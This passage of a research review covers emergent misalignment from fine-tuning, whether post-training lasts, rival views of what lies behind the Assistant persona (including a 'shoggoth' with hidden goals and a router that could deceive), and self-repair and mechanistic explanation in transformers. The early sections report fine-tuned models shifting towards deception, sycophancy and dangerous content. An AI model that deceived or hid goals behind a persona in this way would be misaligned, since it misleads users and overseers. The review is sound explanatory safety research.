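The researchers then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned a second time. Response length therefore explains much of the apparent recovery and resistance to renewed misalignment, but not the misalignment in the first stage. The researchers also failed to reproduce a reported link between misalignment and a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's weights. The turn appeared at around step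 200 of the first stage, but the misalignment scores did not change with it.

Misalignment also varies from question to question, and Zhang and colleagues could predict some of this variation before fine-tuning. They recorded the model's activations while it read each test question, and used them to predict how harmless its answers would be after training on bad data. The predictions explained 20–50% of the variation between questions. The pretrained model's harmlessness scores correlated with the fine-tuned model's at about 0.3 on average.

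What the model learned earlier therefore helps determine where misalignment appears, which is consistent with the persona selection model. But activations also reflect a question's subject, and questions on some subjects may be easier to answer harmfully. Different training sets also produced different patterns across the same questions, so the starting model cannot fully explain where misalignment appears.

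One of their datasets consisted of the highest-voted human answers to chemistry questions on a public website. Training on it still produced some broad misalignment, though less than training on the lowest-voted answers did. This result is harder to explain in terms of a malicious character. Perhaps even a knowledgeable forum user is less cautious than the Assistant, or perhaps training on any text unlike the Assistant's usual answers undoes part of its earlier training.

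### One score, several kinds of misalignment

Most studies measure emergent misalignment as the share of bad answers to a few dozen questions or fewer. Domingues and colleagues instead built a benchmark of 3,202 items that scores eight behaviours separately. They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets each, and excluded test items from the same subject area as the training data. For a behaviour that occurs at rate $r$ before fine-tuning and $r'$ afterwards, they defined the shift as

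$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 60% to 80% gives a shift of 0.5, because it covers half the distance to 100%. These three models had similar average shifts but differed in which behaviours changed:

| Model | Average of eight behaviours | Deception | Hallucination | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
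| Gemma-3-4B | 0.22 | 0.58 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

The same was true of individual fine-tuned models. Among 1,317 pairs of models with identical scores on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, the behaviour that differed most typically differed by 0.28, about four times what sampling error would produce. Models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, scored zero on average on those questions, but the fine-tuning still shifted discrimination by 0.18.

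These results fit better with several characters or traits that different data strengthen to different degrees than with one evil character. If fine-tuning only changed how closely each model resembled one character, the behaviours should rise in roughly fixed proportions. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar in GPT-4o, where the toxic persona feature increased illegal recommendations but not factual errors, while a sarcasm feature did increase factual errors.

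Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the differences may come from the random seed. The most susceptible model, Ministral-3-14B, also lost about seven percentage points on capability tests, so some of its apparent misalignment could be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B hardly changed, but this may be because its unusual architecture prevented the adapter from modifying part of the network in 48 of its 64 layers.

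### Does post-trained behaviour last?

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-trained models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour, a property they call elasticity. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text. An ideal code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on a token to which the model gives probability $p$, so lowering the usual training loss also shortens the compressed text. A model of limited size compressing several datasets together does best by favouring the largest.

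Let $D_1$ be the pretraining data, $D_2$ the much smaller post-training data and $D_3$ a still smaller new dataset. Ji and colleagues proved that as $D_3$ grows, compression of $D_2$ worsens faster than compression of $D_1$ by a factor of roughly

$$k = \frac{|D_1|}{|D_2|}$$

With a trillion tokens of pretraining data and a billion of post-training data, $k$, the ratio between them, would be 1,000. They compare the datasets to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

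The theorem describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once, whereas ordinary fine-tuning uses only the new one. It therefore does not explain how a model would keep reverting towards its pretrained behaviour when it is no longer trained on pretraining data. The proof also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main theoretical limitation.

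Their first experiment saved three successive copies of a model during fine-tuning and trained each copy on answers from the others. Training a later copy to imitate an earlier one gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The gap ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096. The loss also depends on how predictable the answers are, so part of the gap may be due simply to earlier copies giving simpler answers.

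A second experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 positive examples, such as safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples started out better but deteriorated faster during the negative training. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. However, the negative examples directly taught the opposite behaviour, so a fall in safety does not by itself show that the models were returning to their pretrained behaviour.

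Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation in which the pretraining data play no special part. They split the effect of fine-tuning into a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current predictions. Let $P$ be the probability that the model's answer will be aligned. In a simplified case where aligned and misaligned answers use different next tokens, the rebound force is

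$$F = -P\,c_{+} + (1-P)\,c_{-}$$

Here $c_{+}$ and $c_{-}$ measure how narrow each kind of answer is, as the sum of the squared probabilities of its possible next tokens. Two equally likely tokens give 0.5, and ten give 0.1. If $P$ is 0.9 and both kinds of answer have two equally likely tokens, the force is −0.4, towards misalignment. With ten tokens each, it is only −0.08. If $P$ is 0.1, the signs reverse, so the force pushes a strongly misaligned model back towards alignment. Data that match the model's current predictions produce an equal and opposite driving force, so the model does not drift when trained on them.

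Huang and colleagues also found that a model that had lost its alignment through later training regained it faster than it had first acquired it. Some trace of the earlier training must have survived, because a pull towards pretraining alone would not explain the faster recovery. In GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code with 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well. That model also returned to its post-trained behaviour. The findings on response length are a reason for caution about the exact speed of such recoveries.

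Pretraining can nevertheless have lasting effects. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training text said about AI. When asked to choose between two actions as an AI assistant, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Adding synthetic documents about well-behaved AI systems, which made up roughly 1% of the training data, reduced this to 9%. On questions that the documents did not cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

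The difference remained after identical post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% and 9%. But the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text, so post-training does not always preserve the models' initial ranking.

### Is there anything besides the Assistant?

Even if the persona selection model is right about much of an assistant's behaviour, it may not explain all of it. Marks and colleagues describe three rival views of what surrounds the character:

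| View | What the rest of the network does |
|---|---|
| Operating system | Simulates characters and has no goals of its own |
| Router | Chooses which character to play, in a way that may serve a goal none of them has |
| Shoggoth, after a fictional monster | Has goals of its own and plays the Assistant as a mask |

On the router view, a model could deceive without playing a deceptive character. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who knows the results and lies, or it could switch to one whose knowledge ends in 2020 and who honestly does not know. Both characters would give the same answers, so researchers would have to look inside the model to tell which one it was playing.

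Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences also affect how a model continues the user's text. In the prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the message stops just before the result. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the outcome leading to the harmless task a probability of 88%, and the other outcome 1%. Its pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes roughly equal probabilities. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions about someone other than the Assistant.

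*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) found the same bias in most of the open-weight models tested. Qwen 2.5 14B assigned about 83% of the probability to the harmless outcome. In one OLMo model, the bias appeared during preference training, the same stage at which steering an earlier OLMo model towards evil had become less effective. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B on risky financial advice reversed the bias, even though the users in the training examples made only ordinary requests.

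This result is consistent with all three views. The Assistant's traits might leak into the other characters the network simulates, or the network itself might have acquired preferences. Nguyen suggests training models to play clearly different characters and checking whether the bias follows the character. Because training could also give the network itself the character's preferences, it would help to change the character by prompt alone as well. If the bias then changed with the character, leakage would be the more likely explanation, but if it stayed the same, some preference would probably lie outside the characters.

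The Assistant may also differ from other characters in kind. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that some post-trained models can recognise text they wrote earlier, but pretrained models cannot. It interprets this as the model recognising the Assistant's writing. When a model with no role instructions reads text it wrote in another role, it predicts the text poorly at first and adjusts only as evidence of the role accumulates.

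Goal-directed behaviour can also come from sources other than characters. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning have mastered chess and Go without human examples to imitate. Marks and colleagues therefore think that much larger amounts of post-training could make language models less like characters. Post-training grew substantially in 2025, but their impression is that the persona selection model remained just as useful for predicting behaviour. They did not measure this.

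## How a behaviour survives damage and disturbance

A language model often keeps its behaviour when researchers remove part of the network, damage its input or disturb its activations while it writes. The weights stay the same in these experiments, so this stability differs from the tolerance to weight changes that flat directions provide. The activity inside the network does change, often making up for part of the damage.

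### What a removal costs

A language model's logits are its scores for the possible next tokens before softmax turns them into probabilities. An attention head's direct effect is the part of the correct token's logit that comes straight from what the head adds to the residual stream. Its total effect is the change in that logit when researchers ablate the head and let every later component respond.

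Suppose a head contributes 2 logits directly, but ablating it lowers the correct token's logit by only 0.5. The rest of the network must have made up the other 1.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define this difference as self-repair:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect} = -0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$$

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a layer's total effect was often smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be larger, since later components may also depend on the layer's output. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on a different prompt. In their examples, a slightly later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP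 layers, which normally lower the score of the leading token, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, where these responses were strongest, they restored about 70% of the lost logits.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single heads and ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia-1B. Many heads showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly, even for the same head. The rest of the network might make up almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on another, in which case the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation.

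### Later heads that take over

The best-studied case is GPT-2 Small completing the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads, called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. When Gong, Lu and colleagues removed all three in *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), the correct name's logit lead over the other name fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight later heads, which Kevin Wang and colleagues had identified as backups in 2022, roughly tripled their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

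An increase after the removal does not prove that the backups produced the repair. Gong and colleagues therefore removed the name movers again while holding the backups at their outputs from the intact run. The lead fell by a further 0.57, so part of the repair depended on the backups' response.

Backups are hard to find in an intact model, because a head that would take over if others were removed can look just like a head that has nothing to do with the task. Gong and colleagues ablated each head twice, once with the name movers present and once without them, and ranked the heads by how much larger their effect was without the name movers. The ranking placed a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads instead of the name movers did similar damage but did not reveal the backups.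 When the researchers applied the ranking to other mechanisms, it agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method is therefore much better established for this circuit than for self-repair in general.

Rushing and Nanda offer an explanation for why the backup heads take over only when the name movers are missing. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names too. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal, which the name movers normally remove once they have copied the name. If the name movers are missing, the signal is still there when the backups read the stream.

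### Rescaling what is left

Some repair needs no other head or neuron to change what it does. Before a transformer converts the final residual stream into logits, a normalisation step divides the stream by a number $S$ proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the step divides by a smaller number $S'$ and enlarges everything that remains. For a head in the last layer of a model whose attention and MLP steps run in parallel, the change is

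$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 16, of which the head contributes 2, and removing the head shrinks the stream enough to make $S/S' = 1.05$. The remaining 14 logits grow by 5% to 14.7, so the model loses 1.3 logits instead of 2, even though no other component has changed its output. A small change in scale matters because it applies to the whole remaining logit, which is usually much larger than one head's share.

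Rushing and Nanda estimated that, on the tokens where a head contributes most, rescaling makes up for about 30% of its direct effect on average. They treat the figure as a rough guide, since the ratio is unstable when the direct effect is small and they had to cap it between 0 and 100%.

Rescaling cannot account for the backup heads. When Gong and colleagues repeated their search with the normalisation fixed at its values from the intact run, the backups kept about 80% of their growth. They also stood out more clearly, because much of the growth in other heads disappeared.

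### Neurons that stop erasing

Components can also work against each other in a normal run. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a token's logit, and a later neuron that reads the head's output subtracts 0.7. Ablating the head removes the 1 but also stops the neuron from subtracting 0.7, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. They found it in small sets of neurons. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons responsible changed from prompt to prompt. In a smaller model, each neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on at most 16% of tokens.

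Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this explains much more of self-repair than earlier studies could show. Those studies compared only two states, before and after removing a component, which cannot distinguish a neuron that switches on when needed from one that always responds in proportion to its input.

They asked four models whether simple statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the evidence for the answer. The researchers varied this signal with a number $\lambda$, where 1 is its normal value, −1 is its value for the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the correct answer. If components switched on in an emergency, their contributions would stay level until the signal had become weak enough, and then rise.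 Most followed a straight line instead:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda$$

For example, a component with $\text{own}_r = -0.5$ and $\gamma_r = -1.5$ contributes −2 in the normal run, −0.5 when the signal is neutral and +1 when it is reversed. The component already opposes the behaviour in the normal run, and weakening the signal reduces that opposition. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative slope $\gamma_r$ a counterweight.

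Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ predicted the contributions at two intermediate values with a typical error of 9% of each component's range. The researchers chose components that promote or suppress truth-related words, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold for the rest of the network. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in the cases they checked, compared with the earlier 30%. But they mostly replaced a neuron's value with one from a similar statement, which does not necessarily shrink the residual stream as removing a whole head does.

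They also tested heads in the GPT-2 Small circuit that completes sentences with names. Seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. This is compatible with Gong and colleagues' finding that backup heads already contributed a little in the intact model and responded more strongly as more name movers were missing. A negative slope only requires a head's contribution to rise as the signal falls. "Backup" may therefore be a misleading name for some of these heads, though the main evidence for the straight line comes from a single task with a one-word answer.

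### Correction without any damage

If repair is part of the network's normal activity, similar corrections should appear in undisturbed runs. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in ordinary text. In five of seven model families, each layer's addition tended to point partly in the opposite direction to the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart did not show this pattern.

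The correction also varied with the size of the output being corrected. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer's output in many cases pointed partly in the direction of what was missing.

To see which parts of the output the next layer corrects, Patrawala and colleagues approximated its response to small changes. If a change $\delta$ lies along a direction with response $r$, then after the next layer it has become

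$$\delta + r\delta = (1 + r)\delta$$

A response of −1 cancels the change, 0 leaves it unchanged and 0.5 increases it by half. Where neighbouring layers opposed each other, the main directions in the first layer's output had responses clustered around −1 and 0.5. The second layer therefore cancelled some of the first layer's output and amplified the rest.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show correction between neighbouring layers. Since GPT-2 Small has the best-known backup heads, self-repair cannot require this correction.

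### Why ablation understates a component's role

Researchers often rank components by how much performance falls when they remove each one. By this measure, the head in the opening example would appear to contribute 0.5 logits, although it contributes 2 in the normal run. The head appears less important the better the rest of the network compensates for its removal. Its backups look unimportant too, because removing one of them changes little while the head is still working.

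A similar problem can arise inside a single attention head, where positions that affect the output can seem not to matter when researchers test them one at a time. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a head assigns weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions whose values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If researchers suppress only the first position's attention score, softmax moves its weight to the second position and the output is still 1. The same happens in reverse if they suppress only the second. If they suppress both, the weight moves to the third position and the output drops to 0.

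Edin and colleagues compare redundant components to two soldiers who shoot a prisoner at the same moment. If either had held fire, the prisoner would still have died, so considering each soldier separately makes both seem innocent. Ablating components together avoids this mistake, but the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test.

The effect of removing a component also depends on what replaces it. Suppose a neuron has a value of 5 on a true statement and 3 on the matching false one. The neutral value is 4, halfway between them. Setting the neuron to zero therefore doesn't remove its signal, but pushes it towards "false" four times as strongly as an actual false statement does ($\lambda = -4$ on the scale that Ahmad and colleagues use). Later components then respond to an extreme signal that they would otherwise rarely or never receive. Replacing the value with an average comes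 closer to neutral, but can still be far off for an individual pair of statements.

Rushing and Nanda think searches for circuits can still work, because repair is usually incomplete and a few components matter far more than the rest. Repair is most likely to mislead in borderline cases, and it can also cause a search to miss whole branches of a circuit. Gong and colleagues compared how the full model and the known name-moving circuit, without its backups, responded to losing the name movers. The responses differed by 0.47 logits, and adding the eight heads their method ranked highest reduced the difference to 0.24.

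### When the input is damaged

A model can also recover when the damage is in the text it reads. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) trained small attention-only transformers to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, then tested them with between 10% and 90% of the numbers replaced by zeros or other wrong values. The ten-layer network still continued about half the sequences correctly when 40% of the numbers were corrupted.

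This is possible because the sequences are redundant. If every step is the same size, two correct numbers and their positions determine the rest. The network still has to give the correct numbers more influence than the wrong ones, which its training never required.

Garg and Beck traced the recovery through the network by patching activations from the clean sequence into the corrupted run and measuring the change in the correct answer's logit. At the first layer, replacing an activation at a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as replacing one at a clean position. By the fourth or fifth layer, the clean positions had more effect, and near the last layer almost all of the effect came from the final position, where the network makes its prediction. They found the same shift in five language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on science questions, reading comprehension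 and common-sense questions.

This shows where the damage matters at each depth, but it is weaker evidence of a special repair process. In any transformer, information from earlier tokens has to reach the final position to affect the answer, so an error the network failed to correct would travel the same way.

Removing half or more of the eight heads in any one layer, even all eight, left accuracy close to its usual level on average. Recovery therefore does not seem to depend on one small group of heads. However, the average is taken across layers, so it could hide a single layer that mattered more.

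When the small network recovered and answered correctly, its activations at the final position kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with those from the clean run, but when it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the last layer. Similarity was a less reliable sign of recovery in the large language models, but a simple classifier could partly predict failure from the first layer's activations, before the model had written anything. The 10% of inputs that the classifier rated most likely to fail contained 16% to 33% of all failures, depending on the model and the kind of damage.

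The researchers then trained the ten-layer network further on corrupted sequences:

| Numbers corrupted in further training | Accuracy on clean sequences |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 70% | 92.2% |
| 90% | 60.0% |

Training with 50% corruption worked best. It raised the level of damage at which the network still got half its answers right from 40% to 90%, with almost no loss of performance on clean sequences. Heavier corruption improved robustness less and made ordinary performance worse. Further training on damaged text also generally helped Llama 3 8B, most clearly in reading comprehension, but the best level of damage depended on the task and the type of damage.

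### Recovering while writing

Steering makes recovery harder because the disturbance continues at every token. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday and academic subjects while steering them towards something irrelevant. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B was explaining probability while a feature for body positions was active. It began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then stopped, said it had made a mistake and gave a mostly relevant explanation. The model made this correction itself, without an intervention from researchers such as activation capping.

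Another language model judged the responses. It split each one into attempts wherever the writer explicitly started again, and scored each attempt from 0 to 100. Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of steered responses, and its last attempt scored higher than its first in 3.8% of steered responses. Each of the four smaller models improved in this way less than 1% of the time. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a second attempt. The large model was also trained differently from the others, so size may not explain the gap. The judge did not count a response that drifted back to the subject without saying so, so smaller models may return to the subject more often than these figures suggest.

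The researchers looked for features that behaved differently depending on whether a response matched its question or belonged to another. They found 26, and setting them all to zero reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features with similar activity did not reduce successful recoveries. So the 26 features contribute to the behaviour, but most of it survived without them. About half of them were more active on relevant text and half on irrelevant text, so it is hard to describe them as a detector of errors.

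A model that restarts its answer after being steered off topic might be detecting the disturbance in its activations, or it might be reading what it has just written. To separate these possibilities, McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings of steered responses to the same model without steering. The unsteered model restarted in 7–13.5% of cases, compared with 2–3% under steering in the matched comparison. About 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. The written text is therefore enough to prompt a restart, and steering makes the model less likely to restart and its corrections less likely to succeed.

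Staying on the subject afterwards may involve more. The researchers compared how relevant the model's steered writing was after three different beginnings:

| Text before the continuation | Average relevance, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 |
| Relevant text of matched length, written without steering | 30.4 |
| The model's own correction | 54.5 |

Relevant text alone accounts for nearly half of the 45.8-point improvement. The rest could come from internal resistance to the steering, or the model's correction may simply be more helpful context because it explicitly identifies the earlier text as wrong.

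### Robustness or by-product?

McGrath and colleagues pointed out that a language model never loses an attention layer in normal use, so spare capacity to protect against that loss would seem to be wasted. Some networks are trained with dropout, which switches off random parts at each step, training the others to compensate, but the model in which they found the Hydra effect was trained without it. They conjectured that gradient descent might sometimes damage a component by accident and so act as a natural form of dropout.

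Rescaling is the clearest by-product because it follows from the arithmetic of normalisation, whatever the network has learned. Counterweights and corrections between layers depend more on training. Patrawala and colleagues found no consistent correction in OLMo 7B after 5% of its pretraining, but it had appeared by 21% and kept growing. These corrections operate on almost every token of undamaged text, so they could have developed because they improve ordinary predictions. One proposal, which Patrawala and colleagues have not tested directly, is that a layer writes several possible interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context. In the number 1,808,202, for instance, a layer might write both "thousand" and "million", and the next layer would remove the wrong one.

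Rushing and Nanda discuss a related possibility, that many layers each reduce whatever error remains in the current prediction. A later layer would then compensate for a missing one without any mechanism specific to damage. But later layers did not seem to compensate in this way for the loss of previous-token heads and induction heads, which fits the severe loss of copying when researchers ablate these heads in small transformers, so any such tendency must vary from task to task.

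Garg and Beck's small networks could tolerate some corruption of their input after training only on clean sequences, so that tolerance was a by-product of learning the task. Further training on corrupted sequences selected for robustness and made the networks much more robust. It is harder to tell whether the large language models' tolerance is also a by-product, because their pretraining text presumably contained many spelling mistakes and missing words.

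Restarts under steering could likewise come from text in which people correct themselves. A prompt telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%. McKenzie and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on artificial examples of self-correction. With more of these examples in its training, the model restarted more often under steering, but its second attempts were no more likely to improve on its first.

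## What it takes to show that a mechanism sustains a behaviour

An attention head can contribute heavily to a behaviour in a normal run even if removing it changes little, because other heads compensate. Adding a steering vector can change a model's manner even if the model doesn't ordinarily use that vector. Researchers who want to show that a mechanism produces a behaviour therefore need more than one kind of experiment. Biologists have the same problem with cells and nervous systems, and philosophers who studied their methods have described what evidence is needed.

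### Parts and what they do

*Thinking About Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) defines mechanisms as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this among the three most commonly cited definitions. For example, when one neuron signals to another, it releases molecules that cross a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. The entities are the cells, molecules and receptors, and the activities are releasing, crossing and binding.

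An explanation must therefore describe what a mechanism's parts do as well as list them. If a mechanism runs A → B → C, each arrow stands for an activity, and the explanation has a gap wherever nobody can describe that activity. The account of copying in small transformers has few such gaps, but for character traits most of the activities have yet to be described.

Carl Craver proposed in 2007 that, to show something is part of a mechanism, it is enough to show that changing its activity changes the behaviour of the whole, and that changing the behaviour of the whole changes its activity. An induction head meets both conditions because ablating it damages copying, and giving the model a repeated sequence makes the head attend to the earlier token.

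Critics objected to the second half. The behaviour of the whole consists partly of the activity of its parts, so nobody can change the whole and then watch the change cause something in a part. Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, replied by restating the test as three experiments on a process that runs from an input to an output. Their example is a worm that backs away when something touches its head:

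| Experiment | In the worm | In a network |
|---|---|---|
| Start the process but block the part | Touch the head with a sensory neuron disabled | Ablate a head on a repeated sequence |
| Drive the part directly | Stimulate the neuron | Patch in or steer an activation |
| Start the process and watch the part | Touch the head and record the neuron | Record the head on a repeated sequence |

They also added a matching condition, which requires the activity that experimenters produce to be of the same kind, and in roughly the same range, as the activity when the system runs normally. For example, touching the worm makes the neuron fire faster, and extreme stimulation can kill the neuron, but touching the worm does not kill the neuron. Both effects are causal, but they don't form a mechanism because they involve different levels of firing.

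Many steering experiments have trouble showing what a feature does at its usual strength. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) describe an experiment in which researchers fixed a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum, and the model declared that it was the bridge. They take this as evidence that the feature is a cause of the model's output and not merely a correlate. It is good evidence that the feature can affect the output, but weaker evidence about what the feature does within its normal range.

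Passing the test is enough to show that a component is part of the mechanism, but some parts fail it. Removing one kidney may have no visible effect because the other takes over, as backup heads do in a network when another head is removed. The test also misses parts that have to stay still. A bicycle won't move without the bracket that holds its pedal spindle, but adjusting the bracket doesn't drive the bicycle. Normalisation layers and attention sinks could play a similar supporting role in a network.

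Philosophers still dispute whether the revised test captures anything special about how parts relate to wholes. *Rethinking Interlevel Experiments* argues that the test reduces this relation to causal mediation, in which an input affects an output through something in between. That would matter little to most interpretability researchers, who already look for mediators.

### Standards for explaining a network

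Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for a mechanistic explanation of a neural network:

- It is about the network itself, not the software around it, such as the procedure that picks each word from the model's probabilities.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network. They give an account of grokking based on a hypothesised "efficiency" of circuits as an example that may not meet this condition.
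- It gives a continuous chain of causes from input to output, rather than a correlation, a purpose or a general law.
- It makes predictions that could turn out false.

An explanation can be faithful to a network in two ways. It is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match. A pocket calculator is behaviourally faithful to a network that adds perfectly, but we can't learn from it how the network adds.

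Williams and colleagues argue that behaviour is evidence about mechanisms as well as the thing to be explained. Edge cases and patterns of failure can favour one proposed algorithm over another. In modular addition, for instance, the pizza algorithm should do poorly on numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which researchers can check without examining the network's internals. Behaviour alone may not establish which mechanism is at work, but it can rule out one that predicts the wrong mistakes.

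### Necessity, sufficiency and faithfulness scores

Researchers test whether a component is necessary by ablating it in a normal run. They test whether it is sufficient by starting from a damaged run, such as one on a misleading prompt, and restoring only that component's normal activation. A component that passes this second test is sufficient only given whatever still works in the damaged run.

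Ablating a head and restoring it can lead to different conclusions about whether it matters. Suppose an answer appears if either of two heads supplies it. Ablating one head changes nothing, so neither is necessary, but restoring either one brings the answer back. If the answer instead appears only when both heads contribute, each is necessary, but restoring one alone does nothing. A researcher who ran only one kind of test would miss both heads in one of these two cases.

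For a whole circuit, a common measure is how much of the network's performance remains when everything outside the circuit is ablated. If $m$ is the score on the task, then

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{full network}) - m(\text{nothing})}$$

where $m(\text{nothing})$ is the score with the circuit ablated as well. If the full network favours the right answer by 3 logits, the circuit alone by 2.5 and the fully ablated network by 0.5, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.8.

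A circuit can get a high faithfulness score because its errors cancel. Suppose it leaves out one head that adds 0.5 logits and another component that subtracts 0.5. Its score could be a perfect 1, even though it lacks two parts that affect the answer in every normal run. The score also depends only on outputs, so it measures what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call behavioural faithfulness. Testing the intermediate steps requires a hypothesis about what each part of the circuit represents.

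### Swapping an intermediate sum

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to test a hypothesis about the mechanism behind a network's behaviour. Researchers write down a simple causal model, match each of its variables to a location in the network, and check that changing the activations at that location has the same effect on the output as changing the variable. If this holds for every variable and every input, the simple model is a causal abstraction of the network, which means it leaves out most of the detail but correctly describes the network's causal structure.

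One example is a network that adds three digits, $x$, $y$ and $z$. The hypothesis is that it first computes $S = x + y$ at some location $L$, carries $z$ separately, and then adds the two. To test this, researchers run the network on (1, 2, 3) but replace the activation at $L$ with the one from a run on (4, 5, 6). In the causal model, this changes $S$ from 3 to 9 and leaves $z$ at 3, so the network should output 12 instead of 6. This test, called an interchange intervention, is activation patching with an exact prediction of the output.

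An output of 12 would not yet confirm the hypothesis. The digits in the second input are each 3 higher than in the first, so replacing any two of them adds 6. A less regular second input, such as (2, 5, 9), separates the possibilities:

| What the network reads from $L$ | Output after copying $L$ from (4, 5, 6) | Output after copying $L$ from (2, 5, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |
| $x$ | 9 | 7 |
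| $x + y$ | 12 | 10 |
| $x + z$ | 12 | 13 |
| $y + z$ | 12 | 15 |
| $x + y + z$ | 15 | 16 |

Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for all pairs of inputs. Three digits give 1,000 inputs and so a million ordered pairs, which a computer can check for a small network. Researchers must also run the corresponding test on the location that carries $z$.

Even a perfect result doesn't show that $L$ holds the sum of $x$ and $y$. If $L$ held them separately, without adding them, copying it from (2, 5, 9) would still give 10. To test for this, researchers can look for a part of $L$ that carries only $x$. If copying just that part changes the output from 6 to 7, the network has kept $x$ available separately.

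*Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies tests of this kind to GPT-2 Small as it adds three numbers from 1 to 10. It considers five states a layer could be in: the three numbers are still separate, one of the three pairs has been summed, or the total is complete. For each candidate variable, the researchers look for a 256-dimensional part of the layer's activations that behaves like that variable when swapped. They measure success by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network gives the predicted output.

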